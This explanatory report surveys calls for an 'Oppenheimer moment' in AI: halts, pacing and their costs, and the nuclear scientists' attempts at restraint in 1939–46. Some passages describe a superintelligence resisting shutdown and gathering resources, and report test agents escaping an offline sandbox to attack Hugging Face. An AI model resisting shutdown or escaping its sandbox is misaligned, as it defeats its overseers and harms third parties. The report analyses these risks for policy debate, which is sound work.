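# Calls for an "Oppenheimer moment" in AI: the case for restraining a dangerous technology before it is fully deployed

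## What is an "Oppenheimer moment", and who says AI faces one?

An "Oppenheimer moment" is the point at which the makers of a technology, or the governments in charge of it, face its dangers and must decide whether to restrain it. The phrase refers to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs. Since 2023, scientists, diplomats, company executives and journalists have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). They use it in different senses, and a few mean nearly the opposite of what the others do.

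Oppenheimer (1904–1967), a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, directed Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory that designed the Manhattan Project's bombs during the Second World War. His team tested the first one on 16 July 1945, and in August the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more. That autumn he called the bomb "an evil thing" (Nautilus, *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer "Destroyer of Worlds" Moment*). Mecklin (2023) recounts what followed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans founded. Oppenheimer and some of his colleagues argued, without success, for placing dangerous nuclear work under an international authority instead of national governments. He then opposed the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Largely for that reason, the government refused to restore his security clearance in 1954,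 which ended his career in public service. The Energy Secretary vacated the decision only in December 2022. Oppenheimer's name now stands for the regret of someone who succeeds in building a dangerous technology and then cannot bring it under control.

### A maker's remorse

The use of the phrase for AI goes back mostly to Christopher Nolan, who wrote and directed the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*. SYFY reported that he told a panel after a screening that July that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this right now as their 'Oppenheimer Moment'". He said they looked to Oppenheimer's story to ask what responsibility scientists have when their inventions may have unintended consequences. He gave much the same account in a WNYC radio interview, *'Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world,' says director Christopher Nolan*.

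This evidence is second-hand. Nolan, a film director, was reporting private conversations in the month his film came out, and neither quotation names a researcher. In Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'*, he demanded that people who innovate "maintain accountability", but he did not ask anyone to stop.

Still, some makers of AI said similar things under their own names. In *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI*, Gardels pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, who left Google in May 2023 and said part of him regretted his life's work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wondered whether he had done "something really bad".

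Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, used the phrase slightly differently in TIME in March 2025. He told Pillay (2025), in *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, that the moment comes when "the builders of the technology realize they're losing control over their creation", and that some chief executives were beginning to feel it. He was thinking of a scene in the film where the military takes the bomb away from the scientists. The parallel is loose, because the scientists in 1945 lost the bomb to their own government, which kept control of it, whereas Tegmark worries that nobody will control AI.

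The remorseful use came back strongly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Nautilus collected the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance of everyone dying as a result of AI at about 50%. These figures are personal judgments rather than measurements, but they show what some of the makers believe. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech he had given at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. In his introduction to it in *Import AI 477*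 (Clark, 2026), he wrote of wanting to be clear about "my own culpability". In December, the Common Dreams essay *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* drew from the Manhattan Project the lesson that scientists have real influence and therefore a heavy responsibility.

Some makers who feel this way resign, as Coxon did. Hubinger has stayed, and says he believes Anthropic is trying its best. Neither choice binds a competitor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that humanity may lose control if AI is built too fast, but that "the authoritarian countries could win" if it is built too slowly, as quoted by Pillay. One person acting on conscience cannot resolve that dilemma, but an agreement might.

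### Restraint before deployment

The best-known call for an agreement in these terms came from Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, at a conference on autonomous weapons that he chaired in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation," he told officials from 144 states. "The preventative window for such action is closing." Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, reports that most of the states present wanted a binding treaty, though several military powers did not.

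Schallenberg was speaking to governments about a technology he had not built and whose worst forms did not yet exist. Most such weapons were still ideas or prototypes at the time, according to Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons*. This report uses his word "window" for the period in which governments or companies can still agree on a given restraint and enforce it. The restraint may be a halt, which is an agreed stop to developing, testing or deploying a technology, for a time or for good. It may also be pacing, which means slowing but not stopping the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

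The historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors had already made the same argument about AI in general, in an essay that Gardels quotes. They wrote that people should reckon with AI "before our politics, our economy and our daily life become dependent on it", because after that it will be too late to repair the damage. Schallenberg also wanted a decision before the harm occurs, but his reason was that the technology moves fast and politics moves slowly.

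Michael Klare, who had reported on the Vienna conference, later used the phrase to mean a failure of restraint. *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* (Klare, 2025) defines it as the time when senior officials choose to unleash a dangerous technology without knowing the consequences or first adopting rigorous safeguards. His example was President Trump's AI plan of July 2025, which set out to remove obstacles to building the most advanced systems. Schallenberg had the same decision in mind, but Klare thinks Trump has made the wrong one.

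### Build first

Alexander Karp saw the same choice but argued against restraint. He runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023), published within weeks of Nolan's remark, he considered whether to rein in or even halt the most advanced AI, and decided against it because America's adversaries would carry on regardless. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, complained in *AI's Oppenheimer moment?* that he had borrowed the physicist's name while avoiding any deep reflection on accountability.

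That is a fair description of the essay, but Karp does have a precedent. He ends with Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in the summer of 1939, which urged the government to look into building an atomic bomb quickly. Those who call for restraint are thinking of 1945 and a weapon they believe should have been controlled before anyone used it, while Karp's camp is thinking of 1939, when Nazi Germany might build it first.

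A later version of the argument assumes that AI will be built. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Torenberg (2026) asked readers to imagine that a private company had owned the bomb in 1945 and had set President Truman conditions for its use. For him, the only remaining question is whom to trust with such a weapon. That September, Galloway (2026) made a similar joke in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, about Oppenheimer raising venture capital and selling nuclear weapons to corporate customers. But he concluded that a few companies take the profits of AI and leave the public with the risks.

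Some people reject the comparison altogether. Kim and Lesher, in *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, objected in July 2023 that greed drives AI, whereas the nuclear scientists had acted out of duty. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. This report returns later to how far the analogy holds. Its subject is the call for collective restraint before deployment, whose chief rival is the call to build first. A maker's remorse matters here mostly as evidence of what the people closest to the technology expect.

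### What counts as deployment

The phrase "before it is fully deployed" is imprecise, because a technology is deployed in stages and people can seek a halt before any of them.

| Stage | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Physicists find in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split | Research: someone finds a better way to build models |
| Working prototype or test | The Trinity test, 16 July 1945 | Training: a company produces a new model and tests it |
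| First use | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 | Internal use: the company's own staff put the model to work |
| Wide use | Thousands of warheads in military service | Public release: customers everywhere use the model |
| Spread to many holders | Nine states have the bomb | Published weights: anyone with the hardware can have the model |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. For AI, "wide use" means hundreds of millions of people using it, but for nuclear weapons it means weapons kept ready, because no state has exploded one in war since 1945.

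The right-hand column uses a few terms that need explaining. A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by running huge amounts of text and other data through the model repeatedly. This takes a great deal of *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. To indicate the scale, Klare put the expected spending of five American companies on new construction in 2025 at $320 billion.

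*Frontier AI* means the most capable general models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. In mid-November 2026 they included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both new that month according to Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies, which is why this stage comes last in the table. Company leaders disagree about whether open weights are a danger or a protection. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), in July 2026 Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gathered other companies behind a letter supporting open weights, arguing that open models give defenders more tools against cyberattacks. Three days later, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter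 controls on chips.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes that President Trump also uses the word for AI in general. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems build more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement. Many people who expect superintelligence think it will arrive this way.

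AI differs from the nuclear case in two ways. The first is that harm can come early. Cho describes an example in *AI's dangerous rush is already raising alarms*. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because this happened during testing, before any question of selling a product, a rule that applied only to public release would not have covered it.

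The other difference is that fission had to be discovered only once, whereas frontier models go through training, internal use and release with every generation, several times a year. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI stopped one model between internal use and public release over safety concerns, though this was only one company's decision. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. AI as a whole has been in wide use for years, and open-weight models have spread too far to be recalled, but superintelligence, if it is possible, is still being researched. Whether it is "too late" therefore depends a good deal on which of these someone proposes to stop.

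### The two claims

The case for restraint rests on two claims. The first is that agreement is easier before deployment, when fewer owners, customers and armies have something to lose. Oppenheimer himself gave a reason to doubt this. He told the panel reviewing his security clearance that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and they argue about what to do with it "only after you have had your technical success". Karp quotes the remark. If Oppenheimer was right about his colleagues, hardly anyone will want to discuss restraint while the fewest people stand to lose from it.

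The second claim is that there is still time to act on AI. In 2023 Project Ploughshares thought there was perhaps enough time to act responsibly. In the spring of 2024 Schallenberg said the window was closing. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work and grew up in Los Alamos, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, that choices over the next year would matter greatly, and that the path was "not inevitable" (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). Hinton gave the US Congress "maybe a year" to act, Common Dreams reports.

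Repeated warnings that the window to act is about to close invite suspicion. Perhaps they came too early, or perhaps they concerned different windows, since Schallenberg was talking about weapons and Wang about machines that improve themselves. The chance to restrain one may end before the chance to restrain the other. Nolan was more pessimistic than either, telling Mecklin that knowledge can't be taken back once it is out. He was right about knowledge, but a bomb also requires uranium and a frontier model requires compute, and neither spreads as easily as an idea.

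## Why stop a dangerous technology before it is fully deployed?

Most dangerous technologies go into use first, and people make them safer afterwards. Governments brought in seat belts, driving tests and speed limits once cars were already on the road. Cars still kill more than a million people a year, and hardly anyone proposes to abolish them. Danger alone, then, does not justify stopping a technology in advance. That takes a longer argument, with five premises:

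1. The technology could cause a catastrophe from which there is no recovery.
2. The harm could come before anyone can learn from smaller failures.
3. Deployment is costly to reverse.
4. No developer can safely stop alone.
5. People would use the time gained to lower the risk.

If any one of these conditions fails, a different policy looks better. If people could recover from the worst outcome, or if smaller failures gave enough warning, they could deploy the technology and fix problems as they appeared, which worked for cars. If the technology were easy to withdraw, it would make sense to try it. If one company could stop safely alone, nobody would need an agreement. If people wasted the time a halt gave them, the halt would only postpone the disaster, along with any benefits.

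For years, even people who feared AI gave little thought to slowing it. According to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the usual response to the idea was "of course not", and people then avoided the subject. The main recent treatment is the philosopher Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and he uses "capability restraint" for everything from pacing to a complete halt. He supports restraint, and especially having the means to apply it ready ("building the brakes"), but he spends much of the essay on how it could fail or do harm.

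### A catastrophe with no recovery

The argument for stopping AI early starts from the fact that nobody can yet tell from a trained model's parameters what it will aim at in a new situation. Suppose a superintelligence had an aim that its makers did not intend. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so the system would have a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. By definition, it would also plan and invent better than the people trying to stop it. If those people failed, they would be dead or powerless and could not try again. Carlsmith calls this "loss of control".

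Estimates of the risk vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a global ban, think doom is almost certain if anyone builds such a system soon. The researchers who spoke up in September 2026 gave figures from above 10% to about 50%. None of them can derive these numbers from data, but the premise requires only that the chance is not negligible. Carlsmith complains that opponents of restraint often avoid this point. He argues that if they admit humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, their position in those scenarios is that "our plan is to die".

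The best-known case that people overstate the risk is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which the two computer scientists restated that September in a guide on their newsletter of the same name. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word is not meant to belittle AI. Before a more capable model can affect society, a company has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so society has many places to intervene and need not worry so much about the speed of research. Even an AI that improved its own design would run into external limits. They also think that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that doing so does not look particularly hard.

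*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes most of this. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough. The 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may well be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

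Much depends on what counts as deployment, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could count testing as deployment, but then the controls would have to work inside the laboratory, before most of the steps in their long chain have begun. The agents' escape is also evidence against the claim that control is fairly easy, although one failure does not show that it is impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against near-certain doom but weaker against a risk of a few per cent, particularly as they say they do not know what comes after the period they describe.

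### Harm before the lessons

Engineers made flying safe largely by investigating crashes. This works if somebody survives to apply the lesson and the next accident resembles the last one. Superintelligence might meet neither condition. While a system is too weak to defeat its overseers, they can learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do once it was strong enough, and they cannot safely find out by letting it become that strong.

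The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that until the most capable systems exist, safety researchers have to work on weaker precursors without knowing the designs that will matter. He doesn't expect later tests to settle everything either. His model assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Such tests can quickly identify a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Real tests could be better or worse.

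However, AI has already caused many smaller failures, and people have learned from them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that chatbots that fed their users' delusions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened when they wrote. They conclude that people are poor at foreseeing harms and that institutions should aim for resilience, meaning the ability to notice harm and react quickly. If they are right, a halt before deployment would keep institutions from getting the evidence they need.

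Correcting a technology after its release seems reasonable for harms that start small. A chatbot may hurt a few users, then a few hundred, and its maker can fix it. Permanently losing control of a superintelligence has no small version, though it can have precursors, such as agents that break out of a test. But a precursor is useful only if someone has time to act on it before the next model arrives, and with new models every few months they may not. If anything, early warnings strengthen the case for pacing development, though they weaken the case for a complete halt today.

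### Deployment that is hard to undo

Open-weight models are the clearest example of a deployment that cannot be undone, because nobody can recall them once they are released. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in an afternoon, but hospitals and armies that have reorganised their work around it will object. If a superintelligence resisted being switched off, people might no longer be able to stop it.

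Halts can also be hard to undo. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone choosing one. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, a little more delay looks attractive. The risk is greatest under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, because development could not continue in any country. Bostrom expects so much from superintelligence that he would consider its permanent loss enormous.

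He concedes that competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless a single authority controlled the date. Carlsmith also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that this is possible, because some developers would get around any actual ban. In any case, a mistaken launch might kill everyone, while a mistaken halt would lead to deaths, possibly a great many, but leave people able to end it.

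### Stopping alone

Carlsmith describes two options for a cautious developer without an agreement. If it is ahead, it can "burn" its lead by using the time for safety work. Otherwise it can drop out of the race. Bostrom puts present leads at a few months, which limits how much safety work a leader could do before rivals catch up. A company that drops out can still publish safety research, but the others carry on and the danger remains. Advocates therefore call for collective restraint, though whether rivals would keep to it depends partly on what each expects the others to do.

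Collective restraint within one country looks fairly ordinary. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. An AI regulator could likewise require each company to show that its next model is safe before training it. The companies could still compete and keep their secrets from one another. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about this kind of restraint.

The same scheme is difficult to apply between rival countries because there is no neutral regulator. If an international body had to approve the next American model, its inspectors would need to see how the model works. If some of them were Chinese, the US government would assume that the design had reached Beijing. The participants could avoid the problem by sharing everything or merging their work into one project, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Either way,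 power would become highly concentrated, which is the possible harm that worries Carlsmith most.

Inspectors can find a large data centre, but checking that nobody anywhere is secretly working on better algorithms would take a surveillance apparatus that he calls "extremely scary". Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could backfire. He adds that an exemption for national security could push AI work out of companies and into the military, where there is less public oversight. Democracies might also give up a lead to authoritarian states, a drawback that Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit.

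Part of the reply is that a race concentrates power too. The winner could be a single company, or a government that gains overwhelming military superiority. Even states that do not fear losing control of AI might join a halt to prevent that. The designers of a halt could also split oversight among several bodies and set an expiry date.

The longer a halt is meant to last, the more intrusive it has to be. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a halt, since experiments also use compute, or AI researchers might speed it up. But if the estimate is roughly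 right, governments could maintain a halt of a few years mostly by controlling chips and inspecting data centres, while a halt of several decades would require policing research itself. The objection about power is therefore far more serious for a long halt.

### Using the time

Carlsmith would use the time gained by a halt mainly for alignment research, with AI systems doing much of the work because human researchers are scarce and slow. A halt would then have to leave some models and computing power available for that research. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to produce more intelligent humans, who could solve the alignment problem later. Carlsmith expects this to take well over a decade, longer than he thinks a halt could last.

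Bostrom argues that a short pause could achieve a lot if it comes late. Once a dangerously capable system exists, researchers can study it instead of guessing, and can use its abilities in their work. He assumes that safety progress would be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several years and very slow after that. He therefore advises moving quickly to the capability and then pausing before full deployment: "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would fall between training and public release.

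One objection to a halt is that it can come too early. If the best safety work needs the real system, a pause several years before that system exists would achieve little. People may then conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse a second one when it would help. A review in the law journal Jotwell similarly concludes from Narayanan and Kapoor's work that safety laws aimed at catastrophe now would be premature and would solve the wrong problems.

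Waiting until the last moment to stop assumes that someone will recognise that moment and that the finished system will be safe to study. It also assumes that the necessary inspection schemes and treaties, which take years to set up, will already be in place. The world may become more dangerous in the meantime if models short of superintelligence make biological weapons easier to produce, which Carlsmith mentions as a reason for pausing earlier. He much prefers a standing requirement that developers meet a safety standard before each new level of capability to a single long pause followed by an unchanged race. Governments could set up these requirements early without stopping anything until the evidence justified it.

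The remaining worry is usually called an *overhang*. If a halt stops only the training of new models, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. If the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halves every eight months, two years of new methods would make the same chips eight times as effective for training. When the halt ended, developers could jump several generations at once, without anyone having experience with the models in between.

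Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that early AI progress compounds, so hurrying now brings the first lethal system forward and leaves less time to prepare. The paper is responding to an argument it quotes, that holding back a particular training technique leaves people underestimating AI for longer and leads to faster progress later.

How much potential for sudden progress builds up during a halt depends largely on its terms. Carlsmith suggests tightening the limits on compute as algorithms improve, and governments could also limit chip production. A serious halt would probably reduce chip orders anyway, since companies buy AI chips to train and run models. Regulators could also lift the restrictions in steps. A halt with none of these features might well end in a dangerous rush, and governments do not always design policies well.

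### What a delay costs

These arguments don't account for the people who, during a halt, would die of conditions that AI might have cured. Bostrom makes this objection most forcefully. He writes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence that went well could end most disease and even ageing. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is deciding whether and when to have a risky operation.

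Suppose a two-year halt cuts the chance of human extinction from 10% to 8%. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, that would save 160 million expected lives. Suppose also that without the halt, AI would have prevented half of the roughly 62 million deaths that occur each year. About 62 million people would then die because of the two-year delay, so the halt would save a net 98 million expected lives. It would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points (62 million divided by 8 billion).

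These numbers are invented for illustration, apart from the population and the yearly deaths, and the result is easy to reverse:

| Change to the example | Lives saved (millions) | Lives lost (millions) | Net (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 62 | +98 |
| The risk falls only from 10% to 9.5% | 40 | 62 | −22 |
| AI would have prevented every death | 160 | 124 | +36 |
| The halt takes six years to achieve the same reduction | 160 | 186 | −26 |
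| Medical AI is exempt, which keeps half the benefit | 160 | 31 | +129 |
| The halt adds 1.5 points to the risk of extinction by another route, such as war | 40 | 62 | −22 |

If the chance of extinction is below 0.8% to begin with, a two-year halt cannot be worthwhile on this count, however well people use the time, because it cannot remove more risk than exists. Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism, if correct, would matter most here. Carlsmith also criticises advocates who talk as though restraint were worthwhile at a risk of 1% or less, whatever the rate of safety progress.

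Even if clinical trials and hospitals are slow to deliver AI's cures, a two-year halt would still delay them by two years, and people would die waiting. Lost economic growth would add to those deaths, especially in poor countries, where higher incomes also save lives. But the calculation counts every death equally. If AI's cures gave each patient ten more years, the halt would take away 620 million years of life. At Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years each, the 160 million people it saved would have about 6.4 billion years ahead of them. Counting lives rather than years is about right only if AI would stop ageing, because then an 85-year-old who died during the halt would lose as much life as a child would.

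Bostrom assumes something close to that. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. He then allows for waiting. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today, *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful one. The best time to wait is

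*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. For most of the values he tries, the best delay is at most a few years. Very slow safety progress argues against waiting because little improves, and very fast progress because the work is soon finished.

The result depends heavily on *m*₀, the death rate before launch. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, which is what 40 remaining years would imply if people died at a constant rate. Carlsmith thinks this is significantly too high, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. In the earlier example, the risk falls from 10% to 8% in two years, so *r* is about 11%. With Bostrom's figure for mortality after a successful launch, the formula gives an optimal wait of zero if *m*₀ is 2.5% and about five years if it is 0.75%.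 Carlsmith's figure seems better here, because *m*₀ applies only during the wait, and most people now alive will not die in the next few years.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately leaves out future generations. In a forum discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström, who is 58 and would like to reach 65, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

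Counting future people makes a halt much easier to justify, though it must still meet a threshold. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, ends civilisation's prospects. If safe superintelligence would remove that danger, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve for several years, but perhaps not for decades. A halt should therefore end once another year of work would reduce the risk by less than the year of waiting adds, even if safety has not been proven perfect.

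The best launch date differs even among people now alive. Someone old or seriously ill has less to lose from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, and Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But he also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should, which is a reason not to let developers choose the date.

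## What did the atomic scientists try to prevent between 1939 and 1946?

The atomic scientists mainly tried to control how nuclear technology spread and was used, although the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" can suggest that they tried to stop the bomb from being built. Leo Szilard tried to keep the physics from Nazi Germany. Niels Bohr wanted the Western allies to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was finished. Scientists in Chicago opposed dropping it on Japan without warning. After the war, Oppenheimer and others designed a scheme to put nuclear technology under an international authority. All four attempts failed. The first three came before Hiroshima, so they are the best evidence in the early nuclear record on whether restraint is easier before deployment.

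### Secrecy, 1939–40

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Germany for London in 1933 and there had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron breaks up an atomic nucleus and releases more than one new neutron, each can break up another nucleus, and the reaction grows exponentially. He soon realised that such a reaction might be used in a bomb. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

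Katja Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, to check the story that he predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her conclusions, which are mixed, and warns that nobody had independently vetted them. Several of his forecasts were right. But it is unclear whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and she finds that it did neither.

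When news of fission spread in January 1939, Szilard guessed that Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris would soon see that it could sustain a chain reaction. He wanted to ask them to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each had the idea independently within about a week. Fermi held back his results after a long argument. Joliot-Curie's team refused and published two papers in *Nature*. The second, published on 22 April, reported a measurement showing that fission releases enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office began a secret project immediately afterwards. Grace concludes that the French publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes.

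Szilard tried to keep fission research secret after fission was discovered, when no one had built a prototype bomb and no government had spent money on one. If early restraint is easy, it should have been easiest then. But Fermi and Joliot-Curie wanted to publish discoveries they had worked hard for, which Ord calls a conflict of interest. Bohr objected because he believed science should be open and rise above national disputes. Szilard had no authority over any of them, so he needed everyone's consent, and one refusal was enough to end the effort. Silence might not have lasted long anyway. Only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before fission became public, and then three more did so in a week.

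Szilard had more success inside the United States. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his results on graphite, which slows neutrons in a reactor, and stopped another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. American authorities later systematically blocked the publication of key results, partly because of his advocacy. Grace thinks his efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

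Secrecy also gave away information. American scientists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and scientists in the foreign programmes that needed the finding seem not to have noticed at the time. But according to Ord, Soviet scientists did notice that the names of prominent physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals, and they concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb.

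### A race with a weak rival

Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler, not from everyone. In August 1939, a few months after Joliot-Curie's refusal, he persuaded Einstein to write the letter to Roosevelt that Karp now cites as a precedent for building first. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits this letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. The letter led Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium, but Grace finds little sign that the committee caused the later acceleration of the work.

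Ord's account supports her. The committee was badly run and short of money. In 1941 British scientists sent it the MAUD report, which set out how to make a uranium bomb, but the committee's head filed the report without showing it to his own scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. The United States did not fully commit to building the bomb until September 1942. It spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before that and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

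By then Germany, the feared rival, had largely given up on building a bomb. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* points out that the Nazis decided against a Manhattan Project in 1942. Hitler had already driven many Jewish scientists out of Europe, and some were now working for the Allies. The Germans also seem never to have considered a bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind of uranium bomb that explodes properly. (With slow neutrons, the heat pushes the uranium apart before much of it has reacted.) Yet the Americans and British did surprisingly little spying on the German programme. The United States sent agents ahead of its troops to find out how far the Germans had got only after the Normandy landings in June 1944.

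Belfield compares this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans hurried to build long-range missiles to match a build-up that the Soviets had decided against. He argues that in both cases well-meaning people believed they were in an existential race, and that by sprinting alone they mainly sped up the development of a dangerous technology. Einstein later described his involvement as the greatest mistake of his life. Belfield concludes that people should be wary of assuming there is a race.

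Szilard had good reason to be afraid in 1939. A German chemist had just discovered fission, and the German war office had a nuclear project. In hindsight, the clearer mistake came later, when the Allies failed to check whether Germany was still a rival and kept working on the bomb after it no longer was. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and Oppenheimer's team tested the bomb ten weeks later.

The rush to build the bomb also helped America's next rival, the Soviet Union. Ord considers the fact that a bomb was feasible one of the most important secrets, because governments were reluctant to spend so much on something that might not work. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that it did work, and the Soviet Union immediately scaled up its programme.

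### Bohr's approach to the leaders, 1944

Bohr, a Danish physicist and Nobel laureate, came closest to what people now mean by restraint before deployment. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, about a year before the first test. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he wanted the Americans to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating international control, and warned that an arms race would follow if they didn't. He asked for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. He did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement, or what would happen to existing factories and uranium.

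Churchill rejected the idea outright because he opposed public concessions, above all to the Soviets. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe think Bohr only left the meeting believing he had, and that his main effect was to make Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Their version seems more likely, since Roosevelt was known for not disagreeing with people to their faces and raising his objections with confidants later.

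Bohr's timing was good in one respect, because the United States did not yet have a weapon to give up. But the project was secret, so he could not appeal to the public, Congress or most other scientists. He had to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill, who were in the middle of a war and did not have to answer to anyone for refusing. Roosevelt had also decided in 1941 to leave nuclear policy to a small political committee. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, then told the atomic scientists not to consider or discuss policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because the scientists had thought about the consequences far more than the politicians had.

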